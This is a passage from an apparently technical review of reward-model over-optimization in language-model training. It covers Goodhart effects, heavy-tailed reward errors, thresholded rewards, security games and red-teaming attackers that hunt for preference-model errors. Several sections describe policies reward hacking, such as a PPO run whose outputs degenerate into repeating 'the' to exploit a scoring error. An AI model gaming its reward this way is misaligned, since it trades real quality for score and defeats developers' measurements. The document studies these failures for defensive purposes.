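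The same construction works for language models. Kwa and colleagues raise the probability of every text that scores above the threshold by the same factor, so the KL divergence between the text distributions equals the KL divergence between the score distributions. A model that generates one token at a time can reproduce any such distribution.

The true reward hardly changes. In the third row, 99.9 percent of responses still come from the part of the reference distribution below the threshold. If the true reward has light tails, a vanishing KL divergence cannot raise its mean. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, since optimization merely achieves nothing. Even if every response above the threshold in the third row had a true reward of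 −5, the average would fall by only about 0.005. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and the theorem establishes the weak form.

### Independent errors with light tails

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has light tails and is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as β falls.

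When the proxy reward is t + e, where t is the true reward and e is the error, the factor exp((t + e)/β) in the logit formula splits into exp(t/β) × exp(e/β). If t and e are independent under the reference policy, reweighting by the second factor does not change the distribution of t. The policy therefore gets the same true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β, and the errors only add KL divergence.

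The theorem as printed omits the assumption that the error is independent of the true reward, which Kwa and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper is required. Without independence, the errors could cancel the true reward exactly. The theorem also requires a stronger condition than light tails. The error's tail has to be thinner than every exponential, as a normal tail is. If it shrinks like exp(−ae), then Z is infinite once β is below 1/a, and there is no optimum whose true reward could grow.

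Two further theorems consider a cruder kind of optimization than the KL penalty, which keeps only responses that score above a rising threshold. The error is again independent of the true reward. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and the true reward a much lighter one, the average true reward of the remaining responses returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thin enough, this average grows without limit.

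Suppose the true reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. By Bayes' rule, observing a score s multiplies the odds that the response is good by the error's density at s − 1 divided by its density at s. The table gives this factor for three kinds of error.

| Score | Normal (standard deviation 1) | Laplace (scale 1) | Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
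| 10 | 13,360 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

With normal errors, a higher score is always better evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, the evidence stops improving as the score rises. With Student's t errors, a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality, because an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that as n grows in best-of-n sampling, any bounded true reward approaches its maximum under normal errors, levels off below it under Laplace errors, and returns to the reference policy's average under heavy-tailed errors.

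The return can be too slow to matter. Gui and colleagues show that for Student's t with ν degrees of freedom, it proceeds like n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30, and in their simulations with ν = 30 the true reward was still rising at n = 512. Kwa and colleagues ran similar simulations up to n = 65,536. In five of six combinations with lognormal or Student's t errors, the true reward peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000. They report that it peaked near 100,000 in the sixth, slightly beyond the largest n they list.

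### Tail measurements on reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from Llama 2 7B-chat.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" compared reward model scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, which averages how far the logarithms of the highest scores lie above the logarithm of a cutoff. If the probability of a score above x shrinks like x^(−k), the estimate settles near 1/k as the cutoff rises. Pythia's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because the estimate was near 0.20 at high cutoffs but fluctuated at lower ones. On Llama's responses,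 Starling's scores were close to normal with a longer lower tail, and the estimate never settled. Llama's responses are the more relevant test because nobody uses a reference policy that produces random tokens.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring texts directly. They ran Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise a score, for 1,000 iterations against Starling. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's responses, and has a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama. If a policy gives this text 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama, its KL divergence from Llama is 0.01 × (1,339.7 + ln 0.01) = 13.35 nats, and its gain in proxy reward is 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33) = 0.026. (The paper's formulas contain sign errors, but its published results are right.) With the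 same 13.35 nats, a policy could draw all its responses from the highest-scoring 1.6 millionths of Llama's distribution.

In 2024, at least these two reward models showed no sign of the enormous scores at small KL divergence that the theorem requires. The evidence is limited. A sample of 16,000 responses would probably miss events much rarer than one in 16,000, and a single search over short texts can miss texts with higher scores. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

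Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong in the other direction. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, applied a stricter protocol to toxicity scores of language model outputs. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index (the quantity 1/k above) by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. All four models tested also appeared to have very heavy tails, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2, but the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0 when Zhou undid the squashing of the scores into the range from 0 to 1.

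Newer reward models look broadly similar to the ones from 2024. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses per problem with six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. In 12 of 18 combinations of reward model and dataset, the scores of incorrect responses had a shorter upper tail than lower tail. For one of the models, RAMO, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test on the scores of correct responses 47 percent of the time. Student's t passed only 53 percent of the time, while a normal distribution with added skew passed 74 percent of the time. The scores therefore seem to be non-normal mainly because they are skewed. However, these fits mostly reflect the bulk of the distribution and are weaker evidence about its far end.

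No one seems to have made comparable measurements of the rewards of agents that act over many steps. Some of those rewards could well have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks for profit, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

### Whether training would find these policies

Heavy tails alone would not make training fail in the way the theorem describes. The policies in the first table show that the penalized objective has no maximum, but other policies also score highly. Kwa and colleagues think continued training would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, in which case the true reward might also rise.

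In practice, PPO and best-of-n can only favor responses they have drawn, and only about one in 10¹⁸ responses from the reference policy would exceed the third row's threshold of a million. Best-of-60,000, the largest n in Gao and colleagues' experiments, would have a median top score of about 46 under the same distribution. A partial responder that works from samples is therefore much less exposed than the exact optimizer, because it has not sampled the worst errors.

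This protection disappears if the policy can reach the exploit through small changes that each raise the score, because it then doesn't have to sample an extreme score by luck at the start. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this with PPO on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. They used a reward model's score as the true reward and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text with more instances of "the" than usual. Later its responses consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The run shows that the failure can occur, but not that it is common, since Kwa and colleagues built the error themselves and left out the reward clipping that would have prevented it.

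### Errors that depend on the true reward

Gao and colleagues measured a clear decline in true reward, although the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments were not independent of the true reward. This is plausible because the features that make a reward model overrate a response, such as padding or flattery, often make the response worse. In the three-response example, the dependence is complete because the only error is on the only harmful response.

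Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the case in which true reward and error are jointly normal and correlated. Selecting for a high score raises the true reward without limit as long as the true reward varies more than the error. If the error varies more, a strong enough negative correlation makes selection lower the true reward instead. Suppose the true reward has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The covariance of true and proxy reward is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the logit policy's expected true reward is 0.5/β below the reference policy's for every β, even though the error is not heavy-tailed.

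Uncorrelated errors can do damage as well. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal. The reward model scores responses correctly if their true reward is below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with variance 4 to the scores of the mediocre ones in between. The highest scores then nearly all belong to mediocre responses. They state that the true reward of the selected responses approaches 0, but it approaches 1, because the better mediocre responses need less noise to reach a given score. Their point still holds, since the true reward no longer grows without limit. Gui and colleagues prove a more general version for normal errors whose variance depends on the true reward. If the variance is largest at a single level of true reward, the true reward of the best-of-n choice approaches that level as n grows, even when that level is worse than a random response.

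Real reward models show a related pattern. In 71 percent of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined, correct answers had the higher average score, but the scores of incorrect answers varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, the logit policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

exp( (difference in means)/β − (difference in variances)/(2β²) ).

For RAMO on grade-school math problems, the average difference was 1.2 in means and 0.91 in variances. With those values, accuracy would peak at β ≈ 0.76 and drop below the reference policy's once β falls below about 0.38. The actual turning points are probably at smaller β, because RAMO's scores have short upper tails. In the best-of-n experiments, accuracy averaged over all problems was still rising at n = 8,192 for the reward models with published figures, but it fell sharply on the problems where exploitation occurred. On those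 problems, accuracy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B fell from 15.7 percent at n = 32 to 4.9 percent at n = 8,192.

Gui and colleagues looked for declines of this kind in 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of responses by score was less accurate than the average response. One of the reward models was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the same family that had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. The spread of the top scores did not help predict where limiting n would be useful, but the accuracy of the top-scoring responses and the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking responses both predicted it very well. To judge whether a reward model is safe to optimize, a developer therefore needs labels for high-scoring responses as well as the shape of the score distribution.

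Heavy-tailed errors can also depend on the true reward. In a second example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the true reward is never negative and averages 1, and heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where the true reward is lowest. Selecting scores above 100 times the smallest possible error lowers the average true reward to about 0.0001 when the tail of the error shrinks like 1/x², and to about 0.000001 when it shrinks like 1/x³. The lighter tail does more harm here because a large error is then a stronger sign that the true reward is low.

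### Bounded rewards

A bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail, so the theorem does not apply to it. But every reward model with a limited input length is technically bounded, because there are only finitely many texts to score. In practice, the important quantity is the range of scores relative to β.

If the highest and lowest scores differ by B, the logit policy raises no response's probability by more than a factor of exp(B/β), so a sufficiently rare exploit is harmless. To become as likely as a typical response, an exploit needs a score advantage of about β × ln(1/p), where p is its reference probability divided by the typical response's. If reward errors have a heavy tail, some exploits have this advantage at every β. The text that Kwa and colleagues found would need a β below about 0.002 to become as likely as a typical response.

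Many exploits are much more common than any one exact text. With scores between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.02, exp(B/β) is about 5 × 10²¹, so the bound gives no useful protection against a type of exploit that occurs once in a million responses. In the three-response example, the proxy reward never exceeds 3, but the exploit becomes more likely than the ordinary response once β is below 3/ln 900, or about 0.44. Rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1 would not help, because a proportionally smaller β gives the same policy.

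Clipping does change the policy. Suppose developers cap the scores at 2, so that the exploit scores 2 instead of 3.

| β | True reward, original scores | True reward, scores capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.63 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | −4.78 | −1.02 |

The cap allows stronger optimization before the true reward falls, but the exploit still has the highest score, so the policy eventually favors it. The result depends on where the cap lies relative to the scores of good responses, which the next section discusses.

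Bounding the reward affects best-of-n only if it changes the ranking of responses. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, scaled all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and still observed the true reward rise and then fall as n increased to 1,024. (They use "heavy tail" differently, to mean many responses with scores close to the maximum.) Optimizing a bounded rule-based score can also reduce quality. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained an image generator on how accurately its pictures displayed requested words, a score capped at perfect accuracy. Standard training raised the score but produced noisy pictures with blurry backgrounds.

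Bounding a reward can also introduce an error. If the stock-trading agent's reward stopped changing beyond a fixed profit or loss, the agent would have no reason to prefer a loss just past the limit to a ruinous one.

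## Choosing a reward for a policy that responds only partly

Developers who cap a reward model's scores train the policy on rewards that differ from their own estimates. Capping could not help if the scores were correct and the policy fully best-responded, because a leader who knows the true reward could simply report it and the policy would choose the response with the highest true reward. A logit responder also gives some probability to worse responses, so the leader can do better by exaggerating the differences in reward.

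### Why the truth is not the best report

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a political prompt that has two possible responses. The reference policy gives a left-leaning response 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. Training on these true values raises the neutral response's share to 23 percent, for an expected utility of 1.23. If the leader reports 0 and 3 instead, the share rises to 69 percent and the expected utility to 1.69.

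The reported values equal 3 × (utility − 1). Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the policy, so these values produce the same policy as truthful values would with β at 1/3. Exaggeration here has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference rises from 0.07 to 1.00 nats.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the penalty is for. The leader in this game counts only the user's utility. If it also counted the KL divergence, with the same β as the policy, truthful reporting would be optimal, because the policy trained on the truth maximizes the penalized objective. That policy has a penalized value of 1.16, against 0.69 for the policy trained on exaggerated values. Anyone who accepts Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, in which the reference policy is a prior, therefore has no reason to exaggerate. Wang and colleagues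 accept that the penalty keeps the text fluent but object that it also preserves biases of the reference policy that the user dislikes.

### The best reward within a bound

With no limit on rewards, the leader could give the best response an enormous reward and turn the policy into a nearly full best responder. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict rewards to the range from 0 to B. The leader's problem then has two levels:

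choose r to maximize the expected utility of π_r,

where π_r is the logit response to r and 0 ≤ r(y) ≤ B.

Let k = exp(B/β). The leader can change the odds between any two responses by at most a factor of k, and can produce any policy within that limit. At β = 1 and B = 3, k is about 20.

To find the best of these policies, consider a slightly higher reward for a single response y. With u(y) for the user's utility, the logit formula gives

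d E[u] / d r(y) = π_r(y) × ( u(y) − E[u] ) / β.

A higher reward for y helps if y is better than the policy's current average, and hurts if y is worse. At the optimum no such improvement remains, so every response above the average has reward B and every response below it has reward 0. This is the main theorem of Wang and colleagues. The dividing line, or threshold m, has to be consistent with the policy it produces:

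m = expected utility of the policy trained on the reward with threshold m.

A response exactly at the threshold can have any reward between 0 and B, because making it more or less likely does not change the average. In the political example with B = 3, the threshold is 1.69, so 0 and 3 are the best values the leader can report.

The condition looks circular, but it is easy to solve. Define

F(m) = average over reference samples of w × ( u − m ),

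where the weight w is k for responses with u ≥ m and 1 for the rest. F(m) equals Z times the difference between the policy's expected utility and m, so it is zero at the correct threshold. Raising m lowers every term in the average, which means that F crosses zero only once. Bisection finds the crossing. It starts with the lowest and highest sampled utilities, evaluates F at the midpoint, and keeps the half in which F changes sign. Twenty rounds shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues use ten candidate responses or tokens for this calculation.

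With a hard threshold, a tiny change in score can switch a response's reward from 0 to B. Wang and colleagues therefore mostly use a smooth version,

r(y) = B / ( 1 + exp( −α ( u(y) − m ) ) ).

At α = 0, every response has the same reward, so the policy stays at the reference. As α grows, the reward approaches the hard threshold.

They say their method differs from tuning β because the threshold adapts to each prompt. But a leader who knows the true utilities and can choose β doesn't need a threshold. At any given KL divergence, the logit policy trained on the true utilities has the highest expected utility. This also holds when utility and KL divergence are averaged over many prompts, with one β for all of them. The threshold reward is optimal when someone else has fixed β and the range of rewards is limited. A better argument for it applies when the leader's reward is wrong.

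### When the leader's reward is wrong

In practice, the leader has only the reward model's scores and must compute the threshold from them. In the three-response example with β = 1 and B = 3, the threshold is about 0.70. The good response and the exploit both score above it, so each gets a reward of 3, and the ordinary response gets 0. The exploit's probability falls from 1.7 to 0.7 percent, and the true reward rises from 0.14 to 0.65.

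The exploit becomes less likely even though its reward is still 3, because raising the good response's reward from 1 to 3 moves probability to it from the other two responses. The odds of the good response against the exploit are again 99 to 1, as under the reference policy. In effect, the leader has capped all scores at 1 and then tripled them. Any cap between 0 and the good response's score keeps those odds at 99 to 1 for every β, while a higher cap makes the exploit more likely than the good response once β is small enough.

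The policy trained on the threshold reward is 1.00 nats from the reference. A policy trained on the raw scores reaches the same distance at β ≈ 0.52, where its true reward is −0.47. The threshold reward does better because it ignores how far the exploit's score exceeds the good response's. The policy would be the same if the exploit scored 10, and would change only if the exploit scored above about 46. As with best-of-n sampling, ignoring the size of the difference can also hurt. If the exploit scored only 1.001, the policy trained on the threshold reward would still produce it 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for the policy trained on the raw scores.

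As B increases, the true reward rises at first and then suddenly gets much worse. The table shows the results at β = 1.

| B | Threshold | Probability of good response | Probability of exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | – | 0.226 | 0.017 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.230 | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.684 | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.933 | 0.009 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.968 | 0.010 | 0.92 |
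| 7 | 1.62 | 0.047 | 0.523 | −2.57 |

The switch comes when the threshold passes 1, the good response's score. To find that point, evaluate F at m = 1. The ordinary response contributes 0.9 × (0 − 1), the good response contributes nothing, and the exploit contributes k × 0.001 × (3 − 1). Hence

F(1) = 0.002k − 0.9.

F(1) is zero at k = 450, which corresponds to B = ln 450 ≈ 6.1 when β = 1. For any larger B, F(1) is positive and the threshold is above 1. The good response then counts as worse than average, so its reward drops from B to 0 and only the exploit has a reward.

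At the switch, the good response lies on the threshold, so the leader is indifferent between giving it a reward of B and a reward of 0. The expected proxy reward is 1.00 either way, but the true reward is 0.92 with B and −1.48 with 0. A developer who tracked the expected proxy reward while raising B would see no jump at the switch. The proxy reward would level off near 1 and then climb steeply again, which could serve as a warning.

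A rarer exploit only delays the switch. If the exploit had a reference probability of one in a million, the threshold would pass 1 at B ≈ 13. As B grows, the policy approaches a full best response to the leader's scores and loses the protection that partial response gave it.

Estimating the threshold from a few samples can be safer than calculating it exactly. A set of ten samples from the reference policy contains the exploit only about 1 percent of the time. If the set contains a good response but no exploit, the estimated threshold at B = 7 stays just below 1, and the true reward is 0.93 instead of −2.57.

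### Tests on language models

Wang and colleagues tested their rewards with two methods that steer a model's choice of each token without changing its weights. In ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search), a reward model scores each of the ten most likely next tokens. In controlled decoding, a separate network estimates the reward the finished response will receive. The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, with prompts from the preference datasets HH-RLHF and SHP.

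The researchers compared the smooth threshold reward with the raw score and two kinds of rescaling. Min-max rescaling stretches the sampled scores to fill the range from 0 to B, and standardizing subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Every method used the β that worked best with the raw score before reward hacking set in. The table shows average scores.

| Setting | No steering | Raw score | Min-max | Standardized | Threshold |
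|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 2.65 | 3.37 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 |

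The threshold reward came first in all six settings, but the same reward model guided and graded the responses, so these are gains in proxy reward. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts. The threshold reward's win-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which it did at least as well, averaged 66.8 percent against the raw score, 69.6 percent against min-max and 66.7 percent against standardizing. In individual settings it ranged from 59.3 to 76.0 percent. Because ties count as successes, a rate above 50 percent does not by itself show an advantage. At 66.8 percent, wins outnumber losses only if ties make up less than about a third of the comparisons.

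Grading with a different reward model gives somewhat better evidence. When one Skywork reward model guided ARGS and another graded it, the average score was 3.40 with the threshold reward and 3.20 with the raw score. The gain was smaller with Skywork-Qwen as guide and UltraRM as grader, a pair that disagreed more and ranked 40 percent of response pairs differently. There, the threshold reward raised the average only from −4.58 to −4.52.

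Wang and colleagues also added independent normal noise to the guiding scores, and the results barely changed. An exploit that the reward model consistently overrates would be a harder test.

The ablations on SHP with Qwen tested simpler rules in place of the self-consistent threshold. Capping the scores at B gave 3.29 with ARGS and 2.96 with controlled decoding, the latter below the raw score's 3.10. A threshold at the average sampled score gave 3.30 and 3.18, compared with 3.40 and 3.37 for the self-consistent threshold. In the three-response example, though, the average-score threshold would be safer. The average reference score is 0.10 whatever B is, so the good response keeps its full reward however large B becomes, and the true reward rises toward 0.94 without collapsing.

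These experiments do not directly test the theorem, because the follower was not a logit responder. At each step, the software chose the token with the highest sum of log-probability and reward/β instead of sampling. One result conflicts with the theory. The hard threshold is the best reward within the bound for an exact logit responder, but in the experiments a large B combined with a large α lowered the average score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the policy moving too far from the reference, so they recommend the smooth version. However, the smooth version again gives the exploit a higher reward than the good response. In the three-response example with B = 3 and α = 2, it yields a true reward of 0.25, compared with 0.65 for the hard threshold.

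The choice of B also matters in practice. In a separate experiment with ARGS, stronger optimization raised the average raw score while the win-tie rate against the unsteered model fell below 40 percent. Capping each token's score at 2 prevented this. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. Wang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most T × B/β for a response of T tokens. With 128 tokens, B = 12 and β = 1, the bound is 1,536 nats, which would allow almost any exploit.

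### Rewards designed for limited agents

Reinforcement learning researchers had noticed much earlier that a limited agent may need a different reward from its designer's. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate the reward that guides an agent from the one the designer uses to judge it. For each kind of limited agent, they search for the guiding reward that gives the best results under the designer's reward.

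In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three corridors. It plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and the designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible. A bird rewarded only for eating wanders at random whenever the nearest worm is beyond its planning horizon. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current location, which made it explore systematically. At some planning depths, this helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. It did not help a bird that planned zero steps, because that bird ignores rewards. It also did not help when the bird planned eight or more steps, because eight were always enough to reach a worm.

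The political example has the same pattern. With B fixed at 3, exaggeration adds 0.05 to the user's utility at β = 5, 0.46 at β = 1, 0.53 at β = 0.5 and 0.14 at β = 0.25. The gain is small when β is very large because the policy hardly responds to any reward within the bound, and small when β is very small because the policy already chooses the neutral response almost every time.

The designer's own reward can even be worse than no reward. In a second experiment, the bird could see a worm only when it was in the same place. Rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one every 167. The best guiding reward put almost seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, and with it the bird ate one worm every 13 steps. A bird that could remember where it had already looked ate one every 9.

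Sorg and colleagues found these rewards in advance by running many simulated agents and counting worms. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaces that search with a gradient method that improves the guiding reward while the agent operates. Both approaches need a trustworthy measure of success, which developers who use RLHF usually lack. If they used the reward model as the measure instead, either approach could tune the guiding reward to the reward model's errors.

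### Defenders who plan for quantal attackers

Security games provide the most direct evidence on leaders who plan for a noisy follower. A defender commits to a random allocation of guards, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks a target. If a guard covers target i with probability xᵢ, the attacker's expected payoff there is

Uᵢ = (1 − xᵢ) × reward for success + xᵢ × penalty for capture.

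Against a logit attacker, the defender must also account for targets that a perfectly rational attacker would ignore. If an attack on the second most attractive target would be disastrous, making that target slightly less attractive than the first is not enough, because a noisy attacker will choose the two about equally often.

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested such defenses with an online game based on Los Angeles International Airport. Players chose one of eight gates to attack, knowing how likely each was to have one of three guards. At one gate, the chance of a guard was 59 percent, the reward for success was 8 and the penalty for capture was 3, so the expected payoff was 1.51. Against these players, the defense designed for a logit attacker earned significantly more than COBRA, the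 previous best method, which allowed for limited attacker errors in other ways.

In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues introduced MATCH, a method that does not model the attacker. It limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake in proportion to the attacker's own loss from that mistake. Across more than 100 sets of payoffs, MATCH significantly outperformed the defense designed for a logit attacker, even after researchers had re-estimated the attacker's precision from ample data.

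Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the logit formula but changed the payoff inside it. Instead of the expected payoff, their attacker weighs the figures on the screen separately:

−9.85 × probability of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty.

With these weights, raising protection at a gate by ten percentage points deters an attacker as much as lowering the reward there by 2.7 points, whatever the stakes at that gate. The researchers estimated the weights from only 33 players in ten games. On 100 other sets of payoffs, the new model's predictions were statistically compatible with the players' choices in 51 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for the standard logit model.

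The better model also led to a better defense. The study had 547 people play 11,102 games. Across 22 selected sets of payoffs, the new defense significantly outperformed MATCH in 13 and lost in one. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same attacker payoffs and tuned its main parameter, the new defense won only five comparisons and lost three, so most of its advantage seems to have come from knowing what attackers valued. Against experts from Israeli military intelligence, who played more rationally than the online workers, the new defense also outperformed one designed for perfectly rational attackers, but its lead over MATCH was smaller.

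Developers who train a language model, by contrast, know exactly which scores the policy is training on, because they supply them, but are unsure of their own payoff. The experiments do suggest that using a logit formula with the wrong payoff can be worse than not modeling the follower at all.

### Learning what a follower wants

A leader that does not know the follower's payoffs can try to infer them from the follower's choices. This is easier with a logit follower, because the frequencies of its choices reveal how much it prefers one action to another. A perfectly rational follower with a single best action reveals only which action that is. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, the leader sees a logit follower's choices but never its rewards, and estimates those rewards by maximum likelihood from responses to several leader strategies. When the leader has only old data, it plans cautiously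 wherever those data provide little information about the follower.

A leader may not learn enough from responses to a single strategy, however many it observes. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove this in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* with a game in which each player has two actions. The leader earns 1 whenever the follower takes the first of its two actions. Suppose both players have always chosen between their actions with equal probability.

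Two very different followers, A and B, fit this record. Follower A earns 0.5 more from its first action than from its second when the leader takes its own first action, and 0.5 less when the leader takes its second. For B, these differences are reversed. If the leader mixes its actions equally, the differences average to zero, so both followers are indifferent and choose at random. But if the leader always takes its first action and the follower's precision is 10, A takes its first action 99.3 percent of the time and B 0.7 percent. The leader cannot learn which follower it faces by observing more responses to the equal mixture.

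In the logit formula, the log odds between two follower actions equal the precision times their payoff difference, averaged over the leader's mixture. Each mixture gives one equation for the two unknown payoff differences, one for each leader action, so two different mixtures are needed to find both. In larger games, each leader strategy gives at most b − 1 equations when the follower has b actions.

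Bergerault and colleagues therefore have the leader experiment by choosing, in each round, the strategy whose response should be most informative, given its current estimate of the payoffs and the data so far. After K rounds, the leader's loss from acting on its estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can achieve a faster rate in general. The guarantee requires an initial exploration phase whose length grows exponentially with the follower's precision and the size of its payoffs, because a very precise follower rarely takes an inferior action and the leader waits a long time for informative choices. In simulations of rangers and poachers, the method did as well as or better than the alternatives, including some that learned from players already in equilibrium.

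β and the scores determine how an exact logit policy responds to any reward model, so developers do not face this problem with such a policy. Training runs that leave the logit path are less predictable. Suppose a developer trains a policy on the threshold reward with B = 3 and finds that good responses still outnumber exploits by 99 to 1. Both kinds of response had the same reward, so the developer learns little about how strongly the same training procedure would shift the policy toward the exploit if a later reward model scored it higher.

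## Searching for reward-model errors with a regularized attacker

Developers can look for a reward model's errors before they train a policy on it. One method is to train another language model, the attacker, to produce responses that the reward model probably misjudges. Researchers often add a KL penalty to the attacker's training, so the attacker, like the policy, does not fully maximize its reward and may miss errors that a later policy could reach.

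The penalty can keep the attacker from seeking errors that are not worth correcting, but it can also weaken the attack. In *PROWL* (2026), an attacker looks for situations in which a world model, a network that predicts how a simulated environment will change, makes large errors. Under a weak penalty, the attacker caused such errors by swinging the camera around, and stronger penalties prevented this. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), attackers write prompts meant to draw harmful output from a model, and a larger penalty made the prompts more varied but less effective.

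### The ensemble-variance game

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) sets up the search as a game between two language models. The game looks for errors in preference models, which estimate the probability that people prefer one of two responses to a prompt. An error is a comparison in which people clearly prefer one response but the average prediction of five preference models favors the other. People's preferences are not available during training, so the payoff is how much the five preference models disagree, measured by the variance of their probabilities.

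The leader sees the prompt and writes a response y. The attacker, as the follower, sees both and writes an alternative y′. The attacker tries to raise the variance u(y, y′) and the leader tries to lower it. Each player's objective also includes a KL penalty for leaving its reference policy, with coefficient τ_F for the attacker and τ_L for the leader.

For a given y, the attacker faces an ordinary KL-penalized problem, so its best policy is the logit response to disagreement:

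ω(y′ | y) = ref(y′ | y) × exp( u(y, y′) / τ_F ) / Z(y).

After the penalty, this policy is worth V(y) = τ_F ln Z(y) to the attacker. The leader wants V(y) to be low and chooses

π(y) = ref(y) × exp( −V(y) / τ_L ) / Z_L.

Formenti and colleagues prove that these two policies form the only Stackelberg equilibrium when both coefficients are positive. It is also a Nash equilibrium, so committing first gives the leader no advantage.

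### The attacker's value and the worst case

Fix the prompt and the leader's response, and write τ for the attacker's coefficient. The attacker's regularized value is

V = τ ln E_ref[ exp( u/τ ) ].

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so V is at least the reference policy's average payoff. No payoff exceeds the maximum u_max, so V is at most u_max. Finally, suppose the worst response has reference probability p. Dropping every other response from the average can only lower it, which gives

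V ≥ u_max − τ ln( 1/p ).

The regularized value therefore falls short of the worst case by at most τ ln(1/p). It approaches the worst case as τ shrinks and the reference average as τ grows.

Suppose one response is an error with payoff 1 and reference probability one in a million, and every other response has payoff 0. The last two columns of the table concern later policies.

| τ | Regularized value | Attacker's probability of giving the error | Limit on mean payoff, 1 nat from reference | Limit on mean payoff, 10 nats from reference |
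|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.10 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.998 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 0.72 | nearly 1 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

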